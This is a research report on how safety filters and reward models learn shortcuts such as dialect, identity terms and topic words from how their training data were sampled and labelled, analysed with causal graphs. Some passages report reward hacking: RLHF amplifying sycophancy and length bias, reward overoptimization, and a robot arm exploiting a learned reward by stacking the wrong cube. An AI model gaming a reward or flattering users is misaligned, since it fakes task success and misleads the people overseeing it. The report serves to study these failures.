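# Predicting the shortcuts of safety classifiers from causal models of their training data

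## What is a shortcut, and what is a causal graph of training data?

Online platforms and AI companies use safety classifiers, which are machine-learning models that judge text. One kind, the safety filter, labels a post, a prompt or a chatbot's response as harmful or harmless. A filter built on a language model is also called a guard model. Another kind, the reward model, scores how good an answer is, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Both kinds learn from labelled examples and can come to rely on shortcuts, which are cues that accompany harm or quality in those examples but don't make a text harmful or good. A causal graph is a diagram of the process that produced the examples. In principle, someone could draw one before training and predict which cues a model will pick up.

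"I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary African American English sentence meaning "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective, a toxicity filter from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, scored the first sentence at 95% toxic and the second at 6%. Perspective was trained on labels from crowdworkers who saw only the text. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) still treats this bias as the best-documented dialect penalty.

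Some safety filters still score harmless text as more harmful when it is in African American English, but not all do. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite image prompts in five dialects. An open-source filter from 2022 scored a description of an unmade bed and a laptop at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. It wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in African American English. OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, catching about three percentage points fewer of the toxic prompts in African American English than in standard English.

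### Why training rewards the cue

To train a filter, developers collect texts and store a label with each one. This recorded label can differ from whether the post is in fact harmful. Training then adjusts the model f to make its average loss over the N examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its recorded label, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to yᵢ.

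Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x and picks one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring y depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

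Training looks for the scores r that make the recorded choices most likely. This too is a matter of average error.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 posts, 200 of them in African American English. Annotators marked 160 of those 200 as offensive, and 160 of the other 800. A model that can't tell the posts apart does best by giving each one a 32% chance of being labeled offensive, for an average cross-entropy of 0.63. If it can distinguish only the dialects, it can predict 80% for posts in African American English and 20% for the rest, which lowers the loss to 0.50. The loss doesn't depend on why dialect predicts the label, so training favors using dialect. The benefit shrinks as the model gets better at interpreting content, and it vanishes if content completely determines the label. But if annotators judge the same content more harshly in one dialect, dialect still helps predict the label however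 well the model interprets content.

Average accuracy can hide the errors a shortcut causes. One classifier that Sap and colleagues trained marked 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because so many of them were labeled offensive. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. On CivilComments, a public dataset of online comments annotated for eight demographic identities, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports 92.6% average accuracy for a standard model and 59.0% on its worst group.

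### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails on data drawn differently. The term shortcut learning goes back to this review, which used it to group older ideas such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In one of the review's examples, a model seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

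For safety classifiers, it is more convenient to use "shortcut" to mean the cue itself. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, that the model relies on, and that does not make content harmful or good. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and confidence markers among the common shortcuts in reward models. Dialect may also matter in these models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English.

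Deciding whether a cue "makes content harmful" takes judgement, but it is usually easy. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) points out that names of ethnic groups predict toxicity because those groups are often the victims of harassment. The paper's two annotators agreed about 96% of the time when they sorted predictive words into genuine and spurious. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the same word can be an attack or a greeting, depending on the speaker.

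### The parts of a causal graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) stress in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that leaving an arrow out rules out that direct influence. Most of a graph's assumptions are therefore about which arrows are missing.

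An intervention sets one variable and leaves everything else alone. In one intervention, Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, and the mean rating of African American English tweets as offensive to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through a widely used filter and found average toxicity about 1.8 times higher for African American English. Because this compared different tweets rather than intervening on dialect, part of the gap could come from what people were writing about. A counterfactual example avoids this problem because it is a copy of a text with only one attribute changed, as in Ghimire's pair "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying".

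A filter is counterfactually invariant to dialect if its output never changes under such an edit. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defined this property. Counterfactual augmentation adds the edited copies to the training data so that the cue stops predicting the label. Invariance methods instead penalise the model during training when its outputs or errors vary with an attribute or a data source.

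Confounding and selection can both make two variables associated even when neither influences the other. In confounding, a third variable influences both. For example, if members of a gaming forum share slang and also quarrel a lot, the slang will predict abuse. In selection, both variables affect whether an item is included in the dataset. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts contain a certain slang word and 1,000 are abusive, and that the two are unrelated, so 100 posts are both. A researcher collects every post that contains the word or that users reported, and users reported all the abuse. Of the 1,900 posts collected, only 10% of those with the word are abusive, while all 900 without it are, so in this dataset the word predicts that a post is harmless. In the causal graph, inclusion is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it.

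### Reading associations off a graph

A small graph for a moderation dataset might have these arrows:

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| community → dialect | People write like those around them |
| community → topic | Communities differ in what they post about |
| dialect → text | Dialect shapes spelling, words and grammar |
| topic → text | Topic shapes what the post is about |
| text → recorded label | The annotator reads the post |
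| annotator → recorded label | Some annotators are stricter than others |
| text → inclusion | Researchers find posts by keyword search |
| recorded label → inclusion | Curators drop some posts to balance the labels |

One can tell whether two variables will be associated by tracing every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) passes the association along unless one conditions on it, that is, looks only at cases where it has a given value. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path until one conditions on it. Conditioning on something the collider influences also opens the path, as *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) explains. Every training set conditions on inclusion, so it can open such paths. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) therefore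 draws inclusion as a separate node, and *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) advises looking for colliders on which the data collection conditions.

Two kinds of path connect dialect to the recorded label. One is dialect → text → recorded label, where annotators react to the spelling or grammar itself. The other is dialect ← community → topic → text → recorded label. For example, one community might post more about police violence, and annotators might mark angry posts on that subject as offensive. This path would link dialect to the label even if no annotator reacted to dialect.

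Dialect and topic are associated through community. Looking at a single community blocks that path, but keyword search opens another, because dialect and topic both influence a post's text, and the text determines whether the post is collected. If a search term is everyday slang in one dialect but appears mostly in quarrels elsewhere, the collected posts in that dialect will be less quarrelsome than the rest.

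Annotator and dialect are unassociated before any curation, because on every path between them, arrows point into the recorded label from both sides. This assumes that posts reach annotators at random, so the graph has no arrow from community to annotator. When curators drop posts according to their labels, they open the path, and annotator and dialect can become associated. If curators kept only posts marked offensive, a lenient annotator's remaining posts would be the most strongly worded ones, and their mix of dialects could differ from a strict annotator's.

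Causal graphs of real datasets need more nodes. Sabadin and colleagues note that multilingual guard models rely substantially on machine-translated English data, so a graph of that data would also need a node for the translation system. Even a correct graph is of limited use without overlap, which means that every combination of the relevant attributes occurs often enough to tell their effects apart. If every African American English post in a dataset has a harmful label, we cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of harm using that data.

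### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often run four claims together:

1. Association: the cue predicts the label in the data.
2. Reliance: the trained model uses the cue.
3. Failure under shift: the model makes more errors when the association changes.
4. Amplification: optimising against the model makes the failure worse.

Counting can establish that a cue is associated with a label, but not that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, then edited the cues out and checked whether two trained models' predictions changed. One cue, a word like "always" in the first sentence combined with "never" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it. Three other cues influenced one model, BERT, but not the other, RoBERTa.

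In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training data of agents that can call tools. Tags resembling search metadata, attached to factual questions, raised needless web searches on maths problems by up to 39 percentage points. Tags resembling code, attached to maths questions at the same rate, caused hardly any needless use of the code tool on factual questions. The researchers' explanation is that the agent had learned the search task but made little progress on the maths. They proposed this explanation after seeing the asymmetry, then supported it by swapping the cues. These agents are not safety classifiers, but the lesson that the same data imbalance can lead to different outcomes applies to both.

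Whether a shortcut fails under distribution shift depends on where the association came from. Veitch and colleagues hold the causal arrows fixed and let the confounding or the selection vary, for instance because a filter is used on a different mix of communities or because examples are no longer found by keyword search. A model that relies on the cue then loses accuracy. But if the association comes from annotators' own reactions to dialect, it will reappear in any test set labelled by similar people, so measuring accuracy against the recorded labels will never reveal it.

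Amplification requires optimisation, normally by training a language model against a reward model. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. Optimisation can therefore amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it, and a behaviour that the starting model never shows cannot become more common in this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which training greatly enlarged a slight bias towards long answers in the preference data.

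*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that too much optimisation against a learned reward hurts the real objective. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) restate this pattern, in which true reward first rises roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then declines. They estimate that the distance worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data.

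A causal graph of the data is directly relevant to whether a cue is associated with the label, and to whether a model that relies on the cue will fail when the data distribution shifts. Whether a model relies on the cue also depends on the learner, and amplification also depends on what the language model being trained already tends to write.

### Predicting and explaining

Researchers wrote most causal accounts of shortcuts after they had seen the failure. Sap and colleagues, for example, called the correlations they found "unexpected". Such an account may be right, but fitting a known failure is a weak test, because someone who is free to choose the nodes and arrows can draw a graph for almost any correlation.

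To predict a shortcut before training, a researcher would have to draw the causal graph from what is known about how the data were sampled, written and labelled, without looking at a trained model's errors. The graph alone does not determine which cues a model will rely on, so the researcher would also have to state an assumption about the learner. They would then predict the cue the model will rely on, the direction of its effect, and some cues the model will not pick up, so that the prediction could be shown to be wrong. Finally, they would train the model and test it on counterfactual examples.

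*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicted, before training, when a robot arm would exploit a learned reward model. The arm had to stack a particular cube while a decoy cube lay nearby, and the reward model scored the camera images. The prediction followed the rule that an outcome becomes more frequent when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. It named one of three cube arrangements as the one the robot would come to exploit, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and in neither of the others. But this was a prediction of which behavior training would amplify, made with a finished reward model that could score the robot's initial attempts. Predicting from a causal graph which cues the reward model itself would learn has to happen earlier, using only knowledge of the process that produces its training data.

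## How do human labels come to link harm with dialect, topic and identity?

Researchers built most human-labeled toxicity datasets by collecting posts from a platform, paying several annotators to judge each post, and recording the majority's answer as the label. Dialect, topic and identity terms can become associated with the label at any of these steps. Nearly all the evidence of these associations comes from researchers who had already noticed or suspected a bias.

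### Sampling decides what abuse is about

Random samples contain too little abuse to train on. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, or 10 to 300 in a sample of 10,000. Researchers therefore select text that is more likely to be abusive, often by using search terms. The arrow from text to inclusion in the causal graph represents this selection.

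Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets, including the most widely used one at the time. Waseem and Hovy had built it by searching Twitter for terms likely to accompany abuse, and many of its 16,165 tweets are about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, which came closer to a random sample, the top words are all swear words, slurs and insults.

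If search terms created the association, a filter trained on these tweets should flag harmless talk about sport. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. This is close to a prediction, because the researchers could find the suspicious words by counting, without looking at a model's errors. But they examined this dataset because classifiers did surprisingly well on it, and they don't report predicting the result.

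The classifier also did worse when the cue was missing or no longer useful. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of abuse it catches, was 80.5 on held-out tweets from the same dataset. Removing 25 topic words lowered the score to 74.7. On the five other datasets, it was between 53.0 and 61.7. Those datasets also differ in platform and in what counts as abuse, so the search terms may not account for the whole drop. Still, classifiers trained on the two largest near-random datasets scored about 85 on each other's data, even though one came from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter.

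A few prolific authors can have a similar effect. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. The author is a confounder, influencing both a tweet's style and whether it is abusive. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising these three authors' habits. Wiegand and colleagues did not test separately whether their classifier did so, but they note that two other groups reported good results from giving models information about the author and evaluated those models only on this dataset.

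Search terms can also come to predict that a post is harmless. In 2017, Davidson and others published a dataset of 25,000 tweets that began with a search for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. When Sap and colleagues fitted a simple word-based model to it, "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" counted as evidence against hate speech. All three are on the HateBase list but usually have innocent meanings. As in the slang example above, selection explains the result, because a tweet about birds could enter the dataset without containing anything hateful, while many others entered because they contained a slur.

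Identity terms can predict abuse even without a keyword search, because people use them in insults. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) counted such terms in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The last column below is a rough calculation from their rounded figures, assuming that 9.6% of the comments are toxic, as in their test set.

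| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Early models trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues noticed this before they found the imbalance in the data. To test whether the imbalance was the cause, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. On artificial sentences about many identities, the probability that the model ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of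 random passages lowered it to 0.946. The differences are small, though each figure is an average over ten training runs. They suggest that the balance of the terms mattered, not just the amount of data.

The football shortcut and the "gay" shortcut need different fixes. Adding randomly sampled tweets about football would weaken the football shortcut, because few such tweets are abusive. The "gay" shortcut would probably persist in a larger random sample of Wikipedia comments, because some people on the site do use the word as an insult. Dixon and colleagues had to add text from a different source.

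Commercial filters still had this shortcut in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. It took sentences mentioning a minority group, replaced the group's name with that of a dominant group, and compared the scores. Terms for gay people raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people tended to lower it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

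Because only the identity term changed, this test shows that the services rely on the term and not just that it is associated with their decisions, but it doesn't show where that reliance came from. The companies keep their training data private, so Hartmann and colleagues could only infer that "gay" had appeared mostly in examples labelled as hateful. Their inference is plausible, because they found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral identity terms in HateXplain, a public dataset, were labelled as hate speech. Reliance on identity terms could also help explain why these services miss hate speech that names no group or uses an unfamiliar name for one. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate speech, although a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

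### Annotators read dialect as offence

Sap and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English, based on its words. In the 2017 dataset, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech". In a dataset of 100,000 tweets that Founta and others published in 2018, it had a correlation of 0.36 with the label "abusive". The dialect is therefore linked mainly to labels for rudeness and abuse rather than hatred.

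No single word accounts for most of these correlations. Sap and colleagues recomputed them after dropping all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time, and almost all held up. The exception was the label "hateful" in the 2018 data, whose correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing in-group forms of the n-word.

Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the association. The one trained on the 2018 data wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American participants as offensive. The researchers acknowledge that this second comparison assumes the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average.

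Correlations like these can't show that annotators react to dialect itself, because topic and keyword search can also link dialect to the label. The dialect measure also depends on individual words, some of which are swear words in other dialects.

Sap and colleagues' priming experiment, the intervention mentioned earlier, avoids most of these problems. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each from three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the last saw the author's likely race. Asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, annotators who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among those told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those told the likely race. Both groups were also less likely to say that the tweets offended them personally, but only the effect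 of race was statistically significant.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because all three groups judged the same tweets, so the tweets' topics, who wrote them and the search that found them can't explain a difference between the groups. In the graph, the experiment holds the text and its causes fixed and changes how annotators turn the text into a label. If annotators had understood the tweets correctly and judged only their meaning, knowing the dialect should have made no difference.

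But the instructions for the two informed groups also explained that certain words and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in African American English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this explanation from the effect of the information about the tweet. Sap and colleagues do not report assigning workers to the groups at random. They give results only for tweets in African American English, so the instructions may have made annotators more lenient in general. Some annotators may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that priming can sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

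The experiment supports the arrow from dialect, through the text, to the label. That arrow implies that a filter will score harmless text as more harmful when it contains features of African American English, even if the dataset covers the same topics in every dialect. Other data are needed to determine how much of the original correlation comes from annotators' reactions and how much from selection.

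More recent results are mixed. In the 2026 tests by Kim and colleagues described above, an older open-source filter had this shortcut, while OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction. Hartmann and colleagues sorted a sample of the commercial services' false alarms by cause. They attributed between 1% and 7% to dialect and, for all five services, a larger share to neutral sentences that mentioned an identity. Those shares depend on how much dialect the test data contained, so they don't measure how strongly dialect affects the services' decisions. Two 2025 papers found similar problems in related models. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* found that the best emotion classifiers predicted anger and disgust too often for African American English, and *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, found that reward models often score it lower.

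Reclaimed slurs are a harder test for filters. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared the judgements of eight language models and guard models, plus Perspective, with those of people from the communities concerned. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every system scored below zero and the best reached only 0.04. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

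Some of this may come from the set-up. The community annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but there is no particular reason to expect a filter that receives only the post to do the same. WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to a chatbot, not for social media posts. The audit also used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3. Chance and Chang could not determine whether the gap between slurs came from training data, annotation or something else, so their results are consistent with the perception arrow but do not confirm it.

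### Annotators' attitudes matter more than their race

If annotators misread dialect because they don't speak it, hiring different people should help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many researchers recruit annotators, but it also cites evidence that experts and crowdworkers have similar biases.

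*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' beliefs relate to their ratings. One group of 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and a second group of 173 rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. Both groups also answered questions about their beliefs. In the first group, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The effects were much smaller for posts in African American English. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating such posts as racist was 0.09, and white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In the second group, conservative annotators rated posts in this dialect as somewhat more offensive.

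The researchers had predicted a difference by race but did not find one. Knowing the dialect may still help, since not every Black American speaks it and many other people do. But the result is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which white annotators misread the dialect and Black annotators do not. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, also found only a small role for race. In 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour, annotators' race changed which kinds of wording predicted a high hate score, but this explained just 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for wording and race separately.

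Stereotypes about the people a post mentions can also affect its label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point annotators gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other annotators fell by about 25%. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the effects on ordinary posts are probably smaller.

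An annotator's background produces a shortcut only if it changes how they react to a particular cue. An annotator who marks everything as offensive adds noise but doesn't link dialect to the label if posts are assigned at random, whereas one who is strict only about posts in a certain dialect does create a link. Both cases have the same arrows in a causal graph, from the text and the annotator to the recorded label, so anyone using the graph to predict a shortcut also has to specify how text and annotator interact.

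The attitude findings imply that filters will underrate anti-Black posts, and the stereotype findings imply that they will underrate attacks on groups that people see as less competent. There is some evidence for both. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that a neural classifier trained on expert labels made errors that followed stereotypes embedded in language. Neither study traced a filter's errors back to the individual annotators whose labels it learned from.

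An annotator's background may affect harm ratings only when something brings it to mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had some annotators talk with a chatbot about their own experience of immigration, religion or gender before they labelled ambiguous posts on the same theme. The system turned each conversation into a short first-person story that the annotator could reread while working. These annotators chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of their ratings, against 9.5% in a comparison group that skipped this stage, and they agreed with each other less. Annotators recruited because they had direct experience of the theme did not give significantly different harm ratings from those recruited because they lacked it.

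This is useful evidence because the researchers changed the annotators' situation instead of only recording who they were. But the study had only 104 annotators and 30 posts, the researchers wrote the posts to divide opinion, and some participants may have guessed the study's purpose. If the effect replicates, a dataset's documentation would need to describe what annotators did before labelling as well as their demographics, because two datasets with the same posts and similar annotators could have different labels.

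### Majority voting removes the minority reading

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe majority voting as the usual way to settle disagreements between annotators. In the graph, each annotator's vote then influences the recorded label only through the majority.

Suppose that 20% of annotators speak a certain dialect and read a phrase in it as harmless, while everyone else reads it as offensive. If each post gets the majority label of three randomly chosen annotators, about 10% of posts with the phrase will be labeled harmless, even though 20% of the votes are for that label. With five annotators per post, the share falls to about 6%.

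Majority voting can also widen a modest difference in perception. If 40% of annotators find a sentence offensive in standard English and 60% find it offensive in African American English, panels of five will mark it as offensive 32% of the time in standard English and 68% of the time in African American English. The 20-point gap between individual judgements becomes a 36-point gap between labels, which makes dialect a more useful predictor for a filter trained on those labels.

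Researchers can keep all the votes and train a model to predict how they split. This retains the minority reading, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. In the same example, the model would learn to score the sentence at about 60% in African American English and 40% in standard English. With a threshold of 50%, it would still flag only the African American English version.

It is harder to show that majority voting has caused errors in real filters. Sap and colleagues (2019) trained on the majority label in the 2017 data and dropped tied tweets, so their false-positive rates combine the effects of voting, sampling and perception. Separating these effects would require training two filters on the same votes, one using majority labels and the other using the full split of votes, and comparing how each responds when only the dialect changes.

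### Disagreement is not always error

Munir and colleagues defend perspectivism, which treats annotators' different labels as legitimate readings by people in different social positions. This report has so far treated such differences as a flaw in the data. Under perspectivism, a model should learn how opinion divides, and the drop in agreement in Munir and colleagues' experiment is a success.

People use different definitions of harm. Sang and Stanton collected 98 definitions of hate speech from laws, platforms and academic papers. Some depend on what the speaker intended, others on the content of the post or the damage it does. They also cite a study in which agreement between pairs of professional moderators had a kappa of only 0.46. Even a small change in the question can change the answers. In the control group of the priming experiment, annotators said that a tweet in African American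 English was offensive to them in 26.9% of answers, but that it could offend anyone in 42.5%.

The objection is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Someone who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and learning about the dialect can correct that. Two people who understand a post about immigration in the same way may still disagree about whether it is harmful, and there may be no further fact about the text that would settle it. The priming experiment suggests that a good deal of the dialect labeling reflects misunderstanding, though we can't tell from it how much.

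The definition of harm also affects what counts as a shortcut. In the attitudes study, people with traditional values rated posts with swear words as more offensive, even when the swearing wasn't aimed at anyone. A filter that reacts to swearing works as intended on a platform that bans profanity, but it is using a shortcut on a platform that bans only attacks on people. A causal graph of a labelled dataset therefore needs a node for the annotators' instructions, and anyone who uses the graph to predict shortcuts has to say which definition of harm the filter should apply.

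## What does a causal graph predict that a table of correlations does not?

A dialect can become correlated with the harmful label because of how annotators react to it or because of how researchers search for data. A table of labels by dialect can look the same in both cases, but a repair that works for one cause fails for the other.

### One table, two graphs

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 posts in each of two dialects. In dialect 1, 270 posts are labeled harmful (27%), and in dialect 2, 135 are (13.5%).

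In graph A, the gap comes from the annotators: dialect → text → recorded label. In each dialect, 10% of posts are truly harmful, and annotators catch 90% of those. They also wrongly flag 20% of the harmless posts in dialect 1 and 5% in dialect 2. The share of posts with a harmful label is then:

Dialect 1: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

Dialect 2: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

In graph B, every label is correct and the gap comes from selection: harmfulness → inclusion ← dialect. Again, 10% of the posts on the platform are harmful in each dialect. But the researchers' search made a harmful post about 3.3 times as likely to enter the dataset as a harmless one in dialect 1, and 1.4 times as likely in dialect 2:

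Dialect 1: (0.10 × 3.33) / (0.10 × 3.33 + 0.90) = 0.27

Dialect 2: (0.10 × 1.40) / (0.10 × 1.40 + 0.90) = 0.135

The two tables match, but the graphs differ in how many flagged posts are harmless. In graph A, 180 of the 270 flagged posts in dialect 1 (67%) and 45 of the 135 in dialect 2 (33%) are harmless. In graph B, all flagged posts are harmful.

One repair is reweighting, which makes some examples count for more than others in the training loss. If each post labelled harmful counts 1/3.33 as much as one labelled harmless in dialect 1, and 1/1.40 as much in dialect 2, the weighted share of harmful labels is 10% in both dialects. In graph B, this restores the platform's true mix. In graph A, it produces the same balanced table but doesn't correct the wrong labels. After weighting, a harmless post has a 7.0% chance of carrying a harmful label in dialect 1 and 3.6% in dialect 2, so even a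 filter that detects harmful content well still learns to score harmless posts about twice as high in dialect 1 as in dialect 2. The totals balance only because the weights also shrink the contribution of harmful posts that annotators labelled correctly.

Relabelling has the opposite pattern. If careful annotators who know both dialects label everything again, the rates under graph A fall to 10% in each dialect. Under graph B, the annotators give the same labels as before, so the gap remains.

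The graphs also predict different results for an experiment in which new annotators label harmless dialect 2 posts that have been rewritten in dialect 1. Graph A predicts that the share flagged will rise from 5% to 20%, and graph B predicts no change. If graph A is right, a filter that copied the annotators perfectly would be wrong about 19% of posts in dialect 1 and 5.5% in dialect 2, and testing it against labels from similar annotators would not reveal these errors. Real toxicity data probably contain both annotator error and skewed sampling, since there is evidence of each.

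A table can also show no correlation between a word and the label when the word affects the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, builds a small grammar for sentences about food. If half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, although changing either one reverses it. In the same grammar, "pizza" can predict favourable sentiment only because writers like pizza, and replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task.

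### Counterfactual invariance and its signatures

Veitch and colleagues worked out what a filter that ignores an attribute should look like in ordinary data. Call the text X, the recorded label Y and the attribute Z, and write X(z) for the text as it would have been had the attribute been z. In this notation, counterfactual invariance of a filter f to Z means that

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

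with exceptions only of probability zero.

Veitch and colleagues split a text into three parts according to its causal links to the attribute and the label. This avoids the hopeless task of listing everything in the text that might matter, such as tone, topic and writing quality. The first part doesn't depend on the attribute, though it may affect the label. The second depends on the attribute but doesn't affect the label. The third depends on the attribute and also affects the label. In one of their examples, the label is whether readers voted a product review helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful, so the added detail belongs to the third part.

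The same feature can have different causal roles in different graphs. Dialect spelling affects the label in graph A, because annotators react to it, but not in graph B. An invariant filter uses only the part of the text that doesn't depend on the attribute, so it ignores the spelling in both cases.

Each post exists in only one dialect, so ordinary data can't show directly whether a filter is invariant. But if it is, its outputs must satisfy certain independence conditions, which Veitch and colleagues call signatures:

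| How the data arose | What must hold if the filter is invariant |
|---|---|
| The label influences the text | Output independent of the attribute among posts with the same label |
| The text influences the label, with possible confounding but no selection | Output independent of the attribute over all posts |
| The text influences the label, with possible selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | Output independent of the attribute among posts with the same label |

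"Purely spurious" means that once you know the attribute and the part of the text that the attribute doesn't influence, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

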